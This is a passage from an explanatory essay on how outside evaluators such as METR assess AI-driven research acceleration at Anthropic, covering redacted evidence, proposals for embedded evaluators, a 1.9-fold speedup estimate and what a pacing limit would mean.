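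METR could share the overall conclusions of its main assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and describes the missing evidence as far as METR was allowed to. Companies will show evidence of restraint to few people if competitors could also learn from it how to advance. Arms inspections conflict with military secrecy in a similar way.

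Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would meet Karpf's main objection, provided that evaluators could report to a regulator and the company could not dismiss them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also promises evaluators from several organisations, which would make it harder for the company to pick a friendly one. Both measures leave open who would pay the evaluators and whether a small team could understand everything happening in a large company. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks.

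### The pace since the proposals

METR began its assessment on 12 August and finished on 29 October, almost seven weeks after Amodei's September essay. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to such tests than its competitors'.

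The estimate mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and real research may be speeding up by a different amount. Simple measures of output can exaggerate the speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Amodei's promise that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing is believable, because a company moving 1.9 times as fast as before could cut its speed by 47% and still match its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. If that is right, removing this help would reduce the rate to about 1.2 times the earlier one. A speed limit on automated research could then cancel most of the recent acceleration while people continued their research at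 close to the old pace. Competitors that kept using AI in their research would gain on a company that accepted such a limit alone.

The assessment compares the last year with the period before it, and the companies had not agreed on a common speed limit by the end of that year, so it does not test whether pacing works. It does suggest that the companies have less time to agree on a limit than many experts had assumed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.
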